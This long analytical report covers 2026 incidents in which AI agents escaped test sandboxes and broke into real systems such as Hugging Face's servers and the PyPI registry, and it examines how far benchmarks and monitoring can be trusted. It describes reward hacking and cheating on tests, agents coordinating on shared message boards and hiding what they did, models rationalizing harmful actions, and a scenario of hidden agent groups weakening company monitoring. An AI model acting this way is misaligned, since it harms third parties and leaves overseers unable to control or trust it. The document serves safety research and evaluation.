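Written reasoning may also become less complete. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its work, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This will affect replays that count a model's actions less than replays that rely on asking the model what it thinks.

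### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that the models had not written down. One of its tools turns a model's internal activity into a short plain-language description. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real. Another tool compares the activity with patterns that usually precede particular words. It detected signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

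These results fit the idea that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the tool that writes the descriptions can produce false ones. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the figure for a model that really was in a simulation, since the tool might sometimes describe a realistic fake website as real.

The evidence of deliberate rationalization is weaker still. When Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless, the tool gave a stable description of an excuse in 103 of 2,430 responses, or 4%. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so even an accurate description of the text would mention building a justification. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own. The case for biased reasoning doesn't depend on them, because the edited replays and the invalid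 arguments are better evidence.

### Outside work on the released transcript

Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could build on its analysis. As of December 5, 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replay of the incident. The UK study is the closest outside check, but it used a different incident involving the same model. Its team also worked closely with Anthropic and shared findings during the investigation. The study's findings about Mythos 5 agree with Anthropic's, and that agreement is still valuable because the institute used its own record, edits and scenarios.

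Outside researchers would find it hard to replay the incidents through Anthropic's public products. When Anthropic ran its public models' cyber classifiers on the incident transcripts, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agent had done anything. Researchers who want to restart Mythos 5 from the transcript would need Anthropic to give them the model with those classifiers off. Anyone can still read the transcript or give it to a model from another developer.

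## What test scores say about capability

Most of the original tests measured what models can do, but the replays measured their tendencies. A capability score counts passes and failures, and either can result from a flaw in the test rather than from the model's ability. If testers mistake such a flaw for a limit of the model, they will underestimate the capabilities they have to contain.

ExploitGym is the best example because its design and results were published in detail about two months before OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox while working on the benchmark.

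### How ExploitGym counts a success

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on known flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program, but the agent has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission. The flag is placed where only such an attack should reach it.

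An attempt succeeds only if the agent captures the flag through the specified flaw, rather than an easier one in the same program. Another AI agent judges this by reading the record of the run. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the targets' standard defenses switched off. The team then repeated the successful tasks with those defenses on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with standard defenses on |
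|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

OpenAI's version left out the judge, which the agents in July did not know, so it counted flags, as in the first column of figures. Dropping the judge from the published results would raise Mythos Preview's total by 44% and GPT-5.5's by 75%, and would narrow the gap between them from 37 tasks to 16. Scores from OpenAI's version are therefore not comparable with published ones.

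### Why a model fails a task

Mythos Preview had the best result but failed 741 tasks. It may have been capable of some of them, since a model can fail a task for several reasons other than inability.

A model can score low because it stops too early. Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. Some of those conclusions may have been right, but the low score partly reflects how soon the model stopped. The same model was far more persistent in Irregular's test.

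Refusals also count as failures. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's default safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned them back on, the filters stopped 88% of its runs before it had used a single tool, and in the rest it never got past examining the target. The lower result therefore reflects the filters rather than the model's capability.

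Missing tools can have a similar effect. ExploitGym supplies no specialized software for analyzing flaws, and its creators think that adding some might raise the scores. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* gives an example from another test. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, ranked 18 models on how well they broke into a company network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos scored 80. Booz Allen then retested Sonnet 5 with an inexpensive piece of added software, and the result undercut the ranking. A real attacker could add the software too, so the first score was a poor guide to the threat.

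A faulty scorer could also fail a good answer or pass a bad one, but this problem seems to be small in ExploitGym. Human experts reviewed 58 runs that had captured a flag, and a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. A judge built on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. It wrongly accepted two of the 28 runs that the experts rejected, both of which attacked the wrong flaw. Only the Opus judge scored Mythos Preview, and errors at that rate would have added about five tasks to Mythos Preview's 157.

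A broken task is harder to rule out. The simplest way to prove that a task is sound is to solve it, and Wang and colleagues recorded solutions to 239 tasks across all their experiments, including some longer runs. This means that only 82 of Mythos Preview's 741 failures were on tasks that the study showed to be solvable. The other 659 tasks could be too hard for the models or impossible for anyone, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

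### How many tasks are impossible

Wijk and colleagues give an estimate of 30 to 40% and attribute it to "the authors", apparently ExploitGym's. Wang and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that some failures may come from flaws that nobody can exploit, but they give no figure. They also say they lack full solutions for every task because exploits are so hard to write, so the 30 to 40% is probably a judgment rather than a count.

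The estimate applies to the target programs in ExploitGym as a whole, not just to the tasks that models failed or that agents discussed on the message board. A target considered impossible may still have other exploitable flaws.

Tasks like this arise because many of the flaws in the test came from automated tools that feed programs random input until something breaks, and a bug that crashes a program does not necessarily let an attacker control it. The agent that started the main message board in July had such a task. It concluded that the program threw away the faulty output without using it, which left an attacker nothing to exploit. The agent took at least seven hours to reach this conclusion, more than three times the limit in the published experiment.

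Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of 898 tasks. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, 584 remain, and 157 is about 27% of those. The corrected score is 25% if the impossible share is 30%, and 29% if it is 40%. GPT-5.5's score rises from 13% to about 21%. The correction multiplies every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the models' ranking.

Impossible tasks lower the highest score an agent can get on a test. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent would score 65%, and a developer who saw that score might think the test could still measure much more improvement.

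The estimate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, so they had solved the other 700 at least once. But if 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, only about 540 to 630 can have a legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's 700 include at least 70 impossible tasks that its models passed without a legitimate solution. The second explanation is plausible if OpenAI was counting flags without a judge, as it did in July.

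### Why two hours did not predict several days

Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes in the first half hour and almost none afterward. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours and had not clearly leveled off by the end. The same two-hour limit therefore gave a fair measure of Opus 4.6 but underestimated Mythos Preview.

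The published overlaps between models imply that together they solved 190 tasks within the two-hour limit. The six-hour runs raised this to 239. Some of the increase may come from having another attempt instead of more time, but either way at least 49 tasks that no model had solved within two hours were solvable. Wang and colleagues tried the longer limit on only two models because of the cost. Cost is a common reason for short limits, but an attacker with more money could run the models for longer.

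Some of OpenAI's agents in July had days instead of hours to work, and tens of thousands were running at once. The number of agents matters because a score averages over many attempts, while a break-in needs only one to succeed. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through a barrier. A test of 898 single attempts would record no successes about 40% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 agents would almost certainly succeed.

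The message board then let every agent use what any agent had discovered. One agent found the first way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and another was the first to run commands there, so the average agent didn't need to be able to do either on its own. A benchmark that runs each agent alone can't measure this effect, whatever its time limit.

ExploitGym's headline score counts a success only when an agent uses the flaw it was given, but agents had to find flaws for themselves to get out of OpenAI's sandbox. The published results did include evidence of that ability, which a sandbox designer who looked only at the headline scores of 157 and 120 would have missed. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 captured 90, through flaws that nobody had pointed out. Wang and colleagues called this an important sign of capability.

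Even the full results were not enough to predict the July attack. The study did not include the research model that carried out most of the attack, and no one had published a score for hundreds of agents working together over several days.

### What a pass can mean

Wang and colleagues read the records of runs in which the agent captured the flag through a flaw other than the specified one, and found two patterns. Usually the agent found a more powerful flaw near the specified one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the specified flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one. The judge was right to reject both, because the test measures how dangerous a particular flaw is. But the second pattern is more worrying than an ordinary success for someone estimating what the model could do to a sandbox.

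So a shortcut can be invalid as an answer and still be good evidence of ability. A leaked answer is different, because an agent that copies it may have no skill beyond finding it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case in which the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by a version of Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real programming problems. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the audit was right, fewer than four in ten of the successes showed that the model could fix the problem. The rest don't show that it couldn't, because a model that finds a solution doesn't need to work one out.

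In another case, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the test it was taking, a web research exercise called BrowseComp, and searched for the answer key. Two of these attempts succeeded and 16 failed. Cutting off internet access would have prevented such attempts, but it wouldn't stop a model from using answers learned in training. ExploitGym is partly protected against both problems because most of its tasks have no full public solution. But some of its Linux tasks come from a program that publishes working exploits, so the judge also has to reject attacks that copy a known one.

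A genuine pass shows only that a model can succeed under the conditions of the test. Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes when standard defenses were turned on. The 45 are a better guide to what it could do to well-maintained software, and the 157 to what it could do to software with those defenses left off.

### How often models cheat

METR (2026) had to decide how to treat cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden checks on its work.

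| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how runs with cheating are treated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but the finding reflects badly on OpenAI's model, so this is little reason to doubt it.

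METR also reports that other models cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, by hacking the evaluation or in other ways, according to its progress report for March to June 2026. Testers who counted passes without reading the transcripts would have recorded those runs as evidence of ability. According to Rogero, METR also found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. That figure includes attempts that failed, so it is a better measure of the model's tendency to cheat than of how wrong its score was.

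It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that mostly found they do, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third that found the opposite. Task difficulty may matter more than capability, since another study found that models that did not cheat on standard tasks could start when the tasks became harder. If so, passes are least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that would show a new ability.

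Reading the transcripts helps reviewers detect cheating. In that same study, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning, so a reviewer who only searches the reasoning for an admission would miss the other 28%. Asking the model not to cheat is less dependable. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original prompt and in 95% after METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

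### Ceilings in the UK cyber ranges

A test has a ceiling when none of its tasks are hard enough for a good model to fail. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's shorter cyber tasks reached this point. The longest of these tasks would take a human expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

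It did so even though the institute had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI uses this limit to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The resulting figure therefore describes only what the model can do within the limit.

The institute's cyber ranges left more room to measure improvement. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take an expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

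This first full solution showed that a model could sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish without human help. It didn't show that the model could do so reliably, or against a well-defended company. The range starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. It has no defenders who respond, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three could easily be due to chance. The same version also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The token budget may partly explain the failures on these ranges. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thought performance would probably keep improving with more.

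The institute then took five months to build Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

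These results are impressive, but a model that sometimes fails can still have a perfect record over 12 runs. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would solve all 12 about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra's record also excludes any run that did not finish. Constantin mentions a misconfiguration in the testing, which is another reason to check how the models got in before assuming every solve was of the intended kind.

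Under a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra would probably both have scored zero, the same as Sol. The quickest reported run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median solve took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

A model that scores zero on a hard range, as Sol did, can still do damage where the defenses are weaker or where it has help. Sol could not break into a carefully secured network by itself, but in July a Sol agent used another model's attack to run code at Hugging Face.

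### When a model passes everything

A perfect score sets a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sometimes all a developer needs to know. UK AISI says that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Genuine passes can support a claim like that because it is about whether the model can do certain things.

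A perfect score can't support the claim that a model is still below some higher capability threshold. To support that claim, the test has to include tasks the model fails, and the developer has to know that it failed them because of its own limits. If the model passes every task, the test provides no evidence for any safety argument that depends on what the model cannot do.

Models with the same perfect score can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, at a median cost of $168 instead of $429. These differences help compare the two models, but they don't show how either would perform on a harder network.

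A developer can also estimate the missing upper limit from other evidence. After its measurement of Sol failed, METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable when no better evidence is available, but trends can change. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A sandbox designed for the capabilities predicted by the trend would have been too weak for these two models.

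It is better to find a test that the model fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in two categories of shorter tasks, simulated network attacks and the discovery and exploitation of flaws. In a third category, evasion, the model scored 52%, about the same as Sol, and it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. A developer who saw only the first two categories could not tell where the model's abilities ended.

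GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's hardened targets appears to show a limit to its capability, but that depends on how much time it had. The model typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy, and Irregular has said that it normally has two to three days for an entire evaluation. Unless the model had comparable time on the hardened targets, it may have failed more because of the schedule than because of limited capability.

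## How the incidents are described and disputed

On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents mainly an operational failure, and six weeks later it added that they were also a failure of alignment. OpenAI first described models "hyperfocused" on a test, and later described four patterns of misalignment. Outsiders have called the same events a routine security lapse, a possible crime, a publicity exercise and a large step toward an AI takeover. Few of them dispute what the agents did, but they disagree about the cause and about what the models knew, and therefore about who needs to make changes and what those changes should be.

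Five descriptions recur.

| Description | Claim about the cause | Claim about what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The model got past a barrier | That there was a barrier, and probably that it should stay inside |
| Misconfiguration | People left a way out open | Possibly nothing, or something false that the testers had told it |
| Reward hacking | The model pursued a passing score by an unintended route | Usually, that the testers wanted a different route |
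| Misalignment | The model tends to act in ways its developers don't want | Either that the action was wrong, or enough that it should have checked |
| Ordinary security failure | Isolation, monitoring and response were too weak | Nothing in particular, since the controls should work regardless |

Several of these descriptions can be true of one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was an escape, an attempt at reward hacking, misaligned behavior and a security failure. They conflict only when someone uses one description to rule out another.

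### Escape and containment

"Escape" fits OpenAI's July test, in which agents broke through the package store, but not the use of a connection that was already open. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* still describes Claude models as escaping a sandbox "that wasn't properly sealed", and says models escape because "they are designed to do exactly that". Developers want these models to be good at breaking into practice targets, but of the 2026 tests described here, only the one with Mythos Preview asked a model to get out.

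Dropping the word doesn't make the other incidents much less serious. Each involved two boundaries, one around the test environment and one around the victim's systems. An open connection removes only the first, and Claude still had to exploit weak passwords and similar flaws to get past the second. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a stranger's login page, but it doesn't explain why the model then broke in.

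Many security practitioners think the second question matters less. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He applied the same judgment to Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the day after their disclosure. He argued that the models had used familiar techniques and that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an agent. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP, in the story that ChinaTechNews carried, that testers should treat their environments like biocontainment labs. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely.

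Testers can apply this view today without a theory of what a model wants or believes, and doing so would have prevented every one of Anthropic's incidents. In TechRadar's article, Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace makes the related point that developers should define which methods are unacceptable and the infrastructure should enforce those limits, so that nobody has to rely on the model to respect them.

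The view is weaker as an explanation of the cause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's sandbox had a barrier, but the agents found flaws in it that its maker did not know about. Most agents also work outside sandboxes, on connected computers, where their own restraint is one of the protections. McKerchar accepts some of this, writing that permission to attack one target does not limit where an agent goes, and that alignment has become an operational concern for security teams.

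### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic reasoned that Claude had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise it was assigned to attack, because the prompt said Claude had no internet access. Anthropic called this belief "arguably" reasonable and said it had seen no model pursue a goal of its own. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but wrote that the distinction was not perfectly sharp and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

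The explanation conflated the belief that a system is fake with the belief that it is real but part of the exercise. Even in the July account, Opus 4.7 had recognized in all four runs that its target was real. The early Opus 4.6, whose incident became known in August, never described its surroundings as simulated, although in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Belief in a simulation could therefore explain at most two of the four incidents.

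On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the claim. It wrote that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had concluded from replays of the incidents that the models showed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

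Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and says it also exposed a failure in the models. It describes the misalignment narrowly, saying that each model kept to its assigned task and none tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic regards the behavior as a more severe form of something it had seen before, such as when Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

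The September explanation is better supported, and Anthropic had less reason to want it to be true. In its July post, published nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic blamed the setup, which suited the post's list of how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic instead blamed models it had trained and audits that gave it no warning. The September explanation is still a developer's assessment of its own products, and Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

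*A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) accurately describes the September findings, including the evidence that Mythos 5 explained away signs of a real system. But it then refers to software that "genuinely believed the whole thing was make-believe", repeating the first explanation, which Anthropic had just withdrawn.

### Does believing in a simulation excuse the action?

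Even if Mythos 5 did believe that the internet was not real, it should have checked before acting. It had reasoned that uploading its package to the real registry would be unacceptable, yet Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The internal research model did test this at length but reached the wrong answer. Its mistake is easier to excuse, although it also read the evidence one-sidedly.

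The timing also counts against Mythos 5. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, around action 70, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. On this evidence, the model chose its plan while it still recognized the risk and only later became certain there was none, so its later certainty can't excuse the choice. However, the exact percentages are unreliable. In another Anthropic experiment, which asked a similar question just before the model committed to its plan, only 10% of answers acknowledged a possible effect.

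Mythos 5 may have had an innocent reason to assume that the real internet was simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward thinking it is in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that a website or application was simulated, and it was right about the simulation. This doesn't justify treating harmful actions as acceptable whenever the surroundings seem fake. That reasoning is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulations from reality.

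Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation, because the model identified the company as real and acted on the assumption that it had permission. When Anthropic asked what system it was attacking, the model gave an average probability of 47% that the system belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

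### OpenAI's "rare" combination of events

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of events and calls it "an outlier scenario". In a summary published the same day, it calls the incident a "warning shot" and names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The descriptions differ in emphasis, since "outlier" suggests that the incident is unlikely to recur and "warning shot" suggests that something like it probably will.

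"Rare" is defensible if it means rare per run. Only a small minority of the agents on ExploitGym used the main message board, and OpenAI says that agents improvised ways to communicate only in rare cases during training. But a low rate offers little protection across the millions of runs OpenAI reviewed, because an event that happens once in 100,000 runs will happen about ten times in a million.

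OpenAI's own examples also suggest that the conditions behind the break-in are common. On May 13, eight weeks before the break-in, an agent in training needed a missing file and reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face. It searched the site and used a token that a user had accidentally exposed. Another agent had to set a specific time on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive permissions, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended in training runs of this size.

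OODA Loop's *What Happened* objects that models in training built a message board for sharing information on how to hack and cheat, without the excuse that they were taking a cyber test. This is a strong point, because the agents that started the first board in May were looking for a data file. An agent on ExploitGym, by contrast, has instructions to attack something, so one could argue that it merely carried the attack too far.

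The label "reward hacking" describes what OpenAI's agents were trying to do, although the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. It may not describe Mythos 5's plan at all, because publishing a malicious package may have been the intended solution.

### What "impossible" means

OpenAI lists "the presence of impossible tasks" among the causes as if it were established. Elsewhere in the same documents, it writes only that some tasks "may be impossible" and that some may have no known solution. The word "impossible" is better supported in two of Anthropic's incidents, where the target had become unreachable. Nobody has shown how many of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models never solved are impossible and how many are only very hard.

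Whether a task is impossible or only very hard may not matter much for predicting an agent's behavior, because an agent that is stuck and thinks the task is hopeless may look for another way in either case. The distinction matters more for assigning responsibility, because an impossible task is a defect in the test, while a test of maximum ability should include very hard tasks. If many of the 198 tasks were only hard, OpenAI's explanation blames ExploitGym too much.

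### Did the models know they were not meant to leave?

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do in cybersecurity. Four days after OpenAI's first post, AFP quoted him as saying, "These models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out". He added that they did it anyway, which suggests that developers don't know how to control their models reliably. If he is right, better instructions may not be enough, because the models already had that information.

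Ladish said this a month before the detailed reports, and the evidence on the Hugging Face attack has since supported him. Some agents wrote down what they knew, so readers don't have to infer it from their behavior. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that the user had asked it to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face. Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution."

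Outsiders still can't compare those thoughts with the full instructions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, but companies can change them, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. The prompt matters because an agent that violates an explicit prohibition is more worrying than one that has to infer the limit.

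Ladish's claim doesn't extend easily to the Anthropic and UK incidents. Those models had reasons to stop, but nobody had told them where.

Ladish was less convincing when he said that OpenAI's model seemed to have escaped "before it even had a plan" for using the internet, and that a model chasing freedom was almost predictable. The agents may not have been aiming for Hugging Face when they got out, but their purpose was to find outside material that would help them pass. Ladish described the same purpose in his plain-language version of OpenAI's statement, where he said the model had tried to get out "in order to find the answer to a test problem" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

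### Cotra's warning about loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, draws the most serious conclusion. Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the known reward hacks of six months earlier. Those hacks typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that continued beyond individual runs, and they tried to hide what they had done.

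On August 30, Cotra added an explanation of how one could lead to the other. After another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents could be motivated to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. She expects agents will probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later systems. By then, governments and militaries might depend on those systems too. The six-month estimate applies only to the ability to keep a hidden group running, not to a takeover, as a commenter under her post also concluded.

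On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left in the package store to regain administrator access to it. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the earlier agents meant the material for a successor, but the episode shows that one model's break-in can help another model even after the original runs have ended.

The 50% figure is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale on which a takeover is 100% and Cotra presents the figure as an impression. She starts from publicly known cases, so part of the jump could reflect what companies had chosen to disclose. The July agents were also still trying to pass a test, and Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Her argument requires a future group to seek lasting control, or at least to find it useful, and the July records don't show agents doing either.

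Another commenter doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description. In this commenter's reading, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and it communicated or hid information because that helped. This explains most of the attack with fewer assumptions, but it explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Cotra's scenario doesn't require agents to start out wanting power.

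The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies loss-of-control indicators to the incident and finds at least two. One is unauthorized acquisition of resources, since the agents had no legitimate basis for reaching the internet, let alone Hugging Face's servers. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues a goal it learned in training in situations where doing so causes harm. The facts fit the first indicator well. The second is a hypothesis about training, and confirming it would require more access than outsiders have had. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, and that removing parts of the training data to see what changes would help.

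Cotra's most practical point is that in the next incident, agents trying to fool human investigators, and not just an automated scorer, could leave much less evidence. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* uses the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" to introduce an interview with her. That concern holds even for readers who reject the 50%.

### Who benefits from the story

Other critics think the companies' accounts make the models look too independent and the companies too blameless. The title of OpenAI's first post described a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to Combs. In her view, it drew attention to what the models could do and away from what OpenAI had done. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute,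 a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container, and said nobody would marvel at the chemical in that case.

Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that the word "rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The word appears in headlines such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), but not in OpenAI's July 21 post. His criticism still applies to the post, because OpenAI made the models the subject of almost every sentence about what went wrong and said the primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities.

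Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing safeguards, using poor sandboxes and monitoring too little to stop a run in time. Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, thought both companies came out looking too good, because OpenAI displayed a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote open collaboration.

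These critics were right about the July post, and the August report supports much of what Hutchins said about monitoring. But an event can be serious even if the account of it is flattering. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion before it knew who was behind it, and Gebru complained that OpenAI had underplayed the matter. In TechRadar's article, Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, went further than the other critics. He dismissed Anthropic's disclosure as an unimpressive marketing move and argued that models are getting dumber, a claim that is hard to reconcile with their results on the UK cyber ranges.

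The dispute over autonomy is partly about which decisions to count. The agents acted autonomously in the sense that no person told them to attack Hugging Face or chose the steps. But OpenAI's staff had prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and made the decisions about training, safeguards and restarting the test. An account of only the agents' choices leaves out the decisions that OpenAI could most easily have made differently.

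## How evaluators changed their tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each stopped some testing when they discovered their incidents, and all three have since announced changes to how they run tests. Most of the changes concern decisions people make, such as whether a test has an internet connection and who watches it, which testers can change without first working out why a model misbehaved.

| What went wrong | Whose test | Main change |
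|---|---|---|
| A connection meant to be closed was open | Anthropic | No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation |
| Agents broke through the one permitted connection | OpenAI | Offline environments, with several barriers instead of one |
| The internet was open on purpose | UK AISI | Staff must justify internet access |
| No monitor was able to step in during the runs | All three | Live monitoring |
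| Staff took hours to stop runs | OpenAI | A central system for halting models |
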